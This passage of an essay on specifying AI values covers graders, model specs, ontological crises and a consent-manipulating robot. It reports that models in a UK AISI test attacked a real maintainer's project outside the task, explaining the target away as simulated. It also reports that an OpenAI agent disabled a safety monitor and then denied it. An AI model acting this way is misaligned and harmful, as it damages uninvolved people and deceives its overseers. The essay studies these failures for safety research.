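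The grader could look for the belief in the model's private reasoning, but developers often avoid rewarding that reasoning because training it to look honest might only teach the model to hide what it is doing. The grader could also use probes like those researchers use to find moral concepts in activations, but a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it too. Training therefore rewards something closer to "does not look dishonest to this grader" than to "is honest". The two differ most often in long tasks, where the grader has far less information than the model about what the model did.

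Tests of the finished model have the same problem. *SpecEval* (2025) turned companies' published principles into test prompts and had language models judge the responses of 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's principles and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. These models are old, and the percentages are hard to interpret because a judge from the same family as the model may share its blind spots. A model that had learned to satisfy graders without being honest could also score very well.

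OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the Spec and gives four reasons: training lags behind changes to the document, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, can't cover every situation, and may produce the right outputs for unintended reasons that lead to different behavior in new situations. The last problem is the hardest to detect by grading because the outputs score well during training.

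### From detailed rules to judgment

If rules lose moral content when someone makes them precise, one response is to write fewer of them and trust the model's judgement. OpenAI has argued against this. Its *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that a model could in theory work out many detailed defaults from higher principles, but says that doing so on the fly would be impractical and make the model less predictable. In March 2026, the company added that a model cannot work out which trade-offs to make between values from intelligence alone.

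In October, OpenAI moved some way towards relying on models' judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new Spec has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation; harm minimisation; honesty and transparency; human agency; and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries and a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

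The honesty value now covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Including the model's actions is sensible, but they are what a grader who reads only the final answer is least able to check. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an example that OpenAI had disclosed the week before, in which an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

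The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the five values still working as rules of action. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support. That is a serious fault in a document meant to teach judgement. For example, honesty, care and harm minimisation all support telling Ana that her medicine has been recalled, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model has learned or how it would choose between them.

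Anthropic goes further in the same direction in its published constitution for its Claude models. It generally prefers good character and judgement to rules, explains the reasons behind its guidance, and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. But its standard for honesty is close to a flat rule. Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as telling a friend that you love a disappointing present. One good reason for this strictness is that a model talks to millions of people, so small deceptions that do little harm between friends could undermine trust on a large scale.

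Both companies write in terms of values, but they still have to go through the steps in van de Poel's chain. Somebody or something has to work out what care requires when Ana asks the robot to skip her evening dose. Readers of a detailed public rulebook can find a bad rule and complain. When the document states only the value, the graders and the model decide case by case. They may decide better, because they can respond to details that no rule anticipated, but outsiders will find it harder to see which trade-offs they made. The final score is still one number with hidden weights, like any reward that combines several moral aims.

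### A harm that models recognise and cause anyway

A model that judges well when asked may still act badly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models on a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported in its October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no real-world harm resulted.

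During the attack, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated. A natural explanation is that it lacked a morally relevant fact and would have stopped if it had known they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in a simulation of the moment just before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

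With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. That is alarming for such a plain instruction, but the large drop suggests that the prohibition influenced the model much more than the fact meant to justify it.

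Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what three models said and what they did.

A model can recognise a harm and still cause it in at least two ways. It may never consider the harm while it is working. In runs where a model attacked, it reasoned explicitly about real-world harm between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Or it may consider the harm and explain it away. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers commonly use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly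 invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

This only partly resembles weakness of will, in which a person does what they know to be wrong, because the judgement and the attack usually came from separate runs. Asking whether an attack would harm someone draws attention to the harm, so the question may have produced a judgement that the model never made while carrying out its task. That would still be a practically important failure, because nobody in the street will be there to ask Ana's robot whether the stranger matters.

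The researchers suspect that alignment training generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, and that training favoured completing the task. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked information about how the models were trained. Their explanation would fit the way graders work, since a grader sees the moral issue when reading a reply to an ethical question, while a score for a security challenge may depend only on whether the model solved it. If so, the two scores measure different things, and good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the other.

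Even measures of behaviour need care, because models can behave the same way for different reasons. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an unsanctioned attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and might behave differently if they were removed.

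Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models have better values or are better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. These findings all come from cybersecurity challenges with safeguards off, and much of the evidence is the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

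OpenAI's new Spec includes a rule that addresses the excuse Mythos 5 used. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is a good rule because the model doesn't have to judge correctly whether a person is real when a wrong answer would benefit it most. Mowshowitz points out that the rule mentions only side effects, when it should cover all effects. A model looking for a way to finish its task could classify the harm to the maintainer as part of the plan, and therefore outside the rule.

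## What happens to a goal when the ontology changes

Mythos 5 had a concept of a real person and misapplied it. A system can also replace the whole model of the world that its designers used to define its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning, but it still has to choose what to do.

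Programmers could avoid an ontological crisis by defining the goal over sensor readings, which every model has to predict. De Blanc rejects this because programmers want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on thermometer readings may tamper with the thermometer.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc instead translates the goal, using simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

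The goal gives a value U to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. The value of a new state s is then the average value of its matches:

new value of s = sum over old states o of φ(o given s) × U(o)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The sensor predictions should agree too:

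φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁

The same should hold with the two models swapped. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, and the last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the old square 2:

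| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle square is worth half a point, although nothing in the original goal made any place half right. That may be harmless in a corridor. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and hopes mainly to get others to work on the problem.

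### Consent in a model of causes

Suppose Ana's robot has the goal of sending her medical records to the pharmacy, but its designer has told it to do so only with her consent. Its first ontology contains people who make choices, and a relation Consents(Ana, sharing). The robot then learns a much more accurate model, which describes people only as processes the robot can predict and influence. This model has no entry for Ana's choice, only a probability that she will say yes to each way of asking: 50% if the robot asks at noon and explains the risks, 80% if it waits until she is tired, and 95% if it leaves out the risks.

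It is unclear what in this model counts as consent. If consent is the word "yes", the robot does best by leaving out the risks when it asks. If consent is a high enough probability of a yes, the robot needn't ask at all. The robot might also decide that consent requires a choice without causes, and that nobody ever makes one. It would then never share records under the rule "share only with consent". The similar-sounding rule "never act against a refusal" would permit it to do anything, because a refusal would also require a choice without causes.

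The idea that consent doesn't exist is the easiest of these to reject. *Rescuing the utility function*, from the online AI alignment reference Arbital, argues that when something we value turns out to be made of something else, we should by default keep valuing it. If people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the motion of particles, they would not have lost any warmth. Similarly, Ana still makes decisions even if they have causes.

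Deciding which causes are compatible with consent is harder. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of people who valued both fires and chilli peppers for their "heat" and then found that the two have little in common physically. They might have to decide again what they cared about. Similarly, Ana says yes sometimes because she has thought about the request and sometimes because she wants to go to bed, and both counted as consent in the old ontology.

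### Finding the concept in someone else's model

A designer who knew exactly what consent was would still have to find it among the robot's internal variables. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains the difficulty with an agent whose only goal is to make diamonds. The programmers could define a diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four others, but they may not know what carbon is ultimately made of or how the agent's model represents it.

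In the thought experiment, the agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its best explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating them. It therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. In effect, it cares only about carbon with no smaller parts, much as the robot in the last example recognised only consent with no causes.

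In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano objects that the problem comes largely from the choice of example. Diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's ontology by hand, which nobody expects to work for human values. An agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same learning process to find programmers in its new physics. Christiano accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thinks this is a strange way to describe it.

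This is a good objection to the diamond story, and language models do learn the word "consent" from how people use it. But people have mostly used the word about askers who could not calculate the effect of every phrasing. Learning that usage may not settle what "consent" means when the asker can calculate those effects.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that learning is also difficult because people's values depend on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a smiling friend is happy. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. But "happy" is a variable in a person's own model of the world, and a better model may have nothing that corresponds to it. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's model will predict badly, but a better model may have no variable for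 the ghosts' happiness.

In the same way, Ana wants to have really consented, not just to feel that she did. Showing her recordings of possible conversations and asking which she prefers would not be enough, because she could approve of one in which she was pressured without noticing.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a concept is sure to survive translation. They assume that two agents make the same predictions about some observations X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable explains all of the connection between the two. One agent's variable Λ is then guaranteed to be a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when it meets two conditions:

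- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. We can measure it from any large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing about one portion from the details of another. Consent seems less likely to meet them. If X₁ is what Ana says at noon and X₂ is how she behaves afterwards, neither settles whether she consented, since a manipulated yes can sound like any other and she may never find out that she was manipulated. Other observations might meet the conditions better, and a concept that fails them may still translate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't apply where the new model makes different predictions from the old one, which is often the reason for adopting it.

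### Matching concepts between existing models

Engineers often replace one language model with another, so researchers can test how well concepts carry over. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found for each word the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation to turn one model's directions into another's, using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions had much the same effects as the second model's own, and the rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map.

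Some directions worked across different kinds of model. The researchers took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a model trained only on text and added it to a model that processes images, which then identified a dog in a photograph as an elephant. In image classifiers that had never been trained with text, transferred directions had only 20 to 23% of the effect of native ones.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with one set of features shared by four small language models. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did. The researchers could then add new models without changing the features or their descriptions. If a designer stated a goal in terms of these features, its wording would not have to change when a new model replaced the old one.

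*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the goal would also keep its meaning. It corrected earlier comparisons for the effects of model size and found that models agree about which items are close neighbours, but it found little evidence that their overall geometry converges. Two models could therefore both place "consent" next to "permission" but differ in how far they place it from "giving in".

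The tools may also find false matches. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that crosscoders, which learn features for two models at once, favour shared features because training rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct both. A tool with this bias could pair consent with a poor substitute in a model that lacks the concept. A successful transfer also doesn't prove that two concepts are the same. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that transfer tests what a direction does in the second model, not whether the two representations are identical.

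These results make it likely that a new language model will have something close to the old one's concept of consent, since both learned from similar text. They are weaker evidence that a model would have a similar concept if it learned about people mainly by predicting and influencing them.

### When the signs of consent come apart

A concept can also fail because the world changes, even if the agent's model does not. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which always went with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and still save the patient. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

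Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering. They think nearly all human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together, and that a concept splinters when those features no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new cases while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers, said in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that the cases form a continuum, from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to a complete change of ontology.

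The robot's skill at prediction splinters consent:

| What happens | Ana says yes | She knows the risks | She would say yes however the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot asks plainly and she agrees | yes | yes | yes |
| It leaves out the risks and she agrees | yes | no | no |
| It explains the risks once she is too tired to argue | yes | yes | no |
| It predicts that she would agree, so it doesn't ask | no | no | yes |

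Only the plain request clearly produces consent. Translating by structure, as de Blanc does, would correctly rule out not asking, because consent in the old model came with a spoken yes. But the tired yes sounds the same as a real one, and Ana may behave the same way afterwards, so the map might match it to "consents" with a probability of 90%. If the robot loses 10 points for sharing records without consent, its expected loss for sharing them after a tired yes is only 1 point, and it will share them whenever it gains more than that. As with the middle square of the corridor, the map has produced an intermediate value, which here replaces a prohibition with a small penalty.

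Translating by behaviour means showing the robot cases with known verdicts and choosing whatever concept in the new model fits them. If the cases include only plain requests that Ana accepted, every column of the table fits equally well. Adding plain refusals would show that knowing the risks is not enough for consent, but the other two columns would still fit. Adding the other three rows would help a lot, but someone has to think of them first. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an agent that honestly reports what it believes, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that says whatever its evaluators would judge to be true gets the same feedback during training as an honest agent.

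Their theorem is about honesty, but the same reasoning applies to consent. "Ana consented" and "an evaluator would think that Ana consented" are either both true or both false whenever the evaluator is right. They differ when the robot fools the evaluator, which is when the difference matters most. The theorem rules out only certainty that a robot will learn the right concept, so a robot might still be quite likely to learn it.

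A more cautious robot could keep all three columns as possible readings of consent and share the records only when every reading is satisfied. It would then accept only the plain request. Requiring a majority would not be enough, because the tired yes satisfies two of the three readings. Requiring every reading is the best of the automatic methods for Ana's case, but it depends on which readings are on the list. If somebody adds "nothing the robot did affected her answer", the robot can never get consent, because every way of asking has some effect. The method also depends on having a safe default. Keeping the records private is usually safe, but not if Ana is unconscious and a doctor needs to know her allergies.

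The remaining option is to ask people what they mean. Arbital recommends this when a concept has several possible matches, but warns that the agent also needs to identify whom to ask, and a new ontology can make that unclear too. With consent, a more immediate problem is that the robot can also predict and influence Ana's answer when it asks her whether a tired yes counts. It could therefore get her to approve a bad way of getting consent.

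One remedy is to set rules for how the robot asks and acts before it has anything to gain from the answer. Ana could require it to ask in the daytime about her records, use standard wording written by someone else, and wait a day before acting. The robot could still exploit any gaps in these rules, but it would have far fewer ways to steer her.

People may also have no settled answer. Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive that makes semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders gain status from owning the only ones, as the AI had planned. Most people have never considered whether making such bears is wrong, and their answer may depend on whether they first think of pets or of servants. An AI that asks them should not treat the opinion it gets as a firm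 instruction.

### When the old concept was wrong

All these methods are designed to preserve the old concept, which is a mistake if the old concept was bad. If a society's ontology leaves some people out of the class Person, a perfect translation into a new ontology will leave them out too. But people have widened that class many times, and most of us think they were right to do so.

Arbital describes how a change of ontology can reopen the question of what a concept covers. As long as people think of minds as indivisible, a chimpanzee either has one or doesn't. Once they learn that minds consist of many abilities, they can see that a chimpanzee has some, perhaps including empathy and planning, but not complex language. Anyone who then redefines "person" in terms of abilities has to decide which ones matter, which the scientific findings alone don't determine. Similarly, a diamond-making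 agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon.

New facts can still show that people were misapplying a concept they already had. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause needless pain, and then learns that fish feel pain, has a reason to treat fish differently even though their values haven't changed. The robot's new model could similarly improve the practice of consent. If it shows that Ana says yes 80% of the time when she is tired and only 50% of the time at noon, she has probably been agreeing in the evenings to things she didn't want, perhaps for years and with human carers too. She and her carers could decide to stop asking her in the evenings.

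A manipulative robot with the same two figures would ask only at night. Both robots have the same ontology but use it differently. To allow corrections while preventing corruption, a designer could let the robot report what it has found and propose a new definition, but keep the old restrictions in force until people accept the change. This would delay some real moral improvements, but it would also stop the robot from deciding by itself that Ana's consent had never meant anything.
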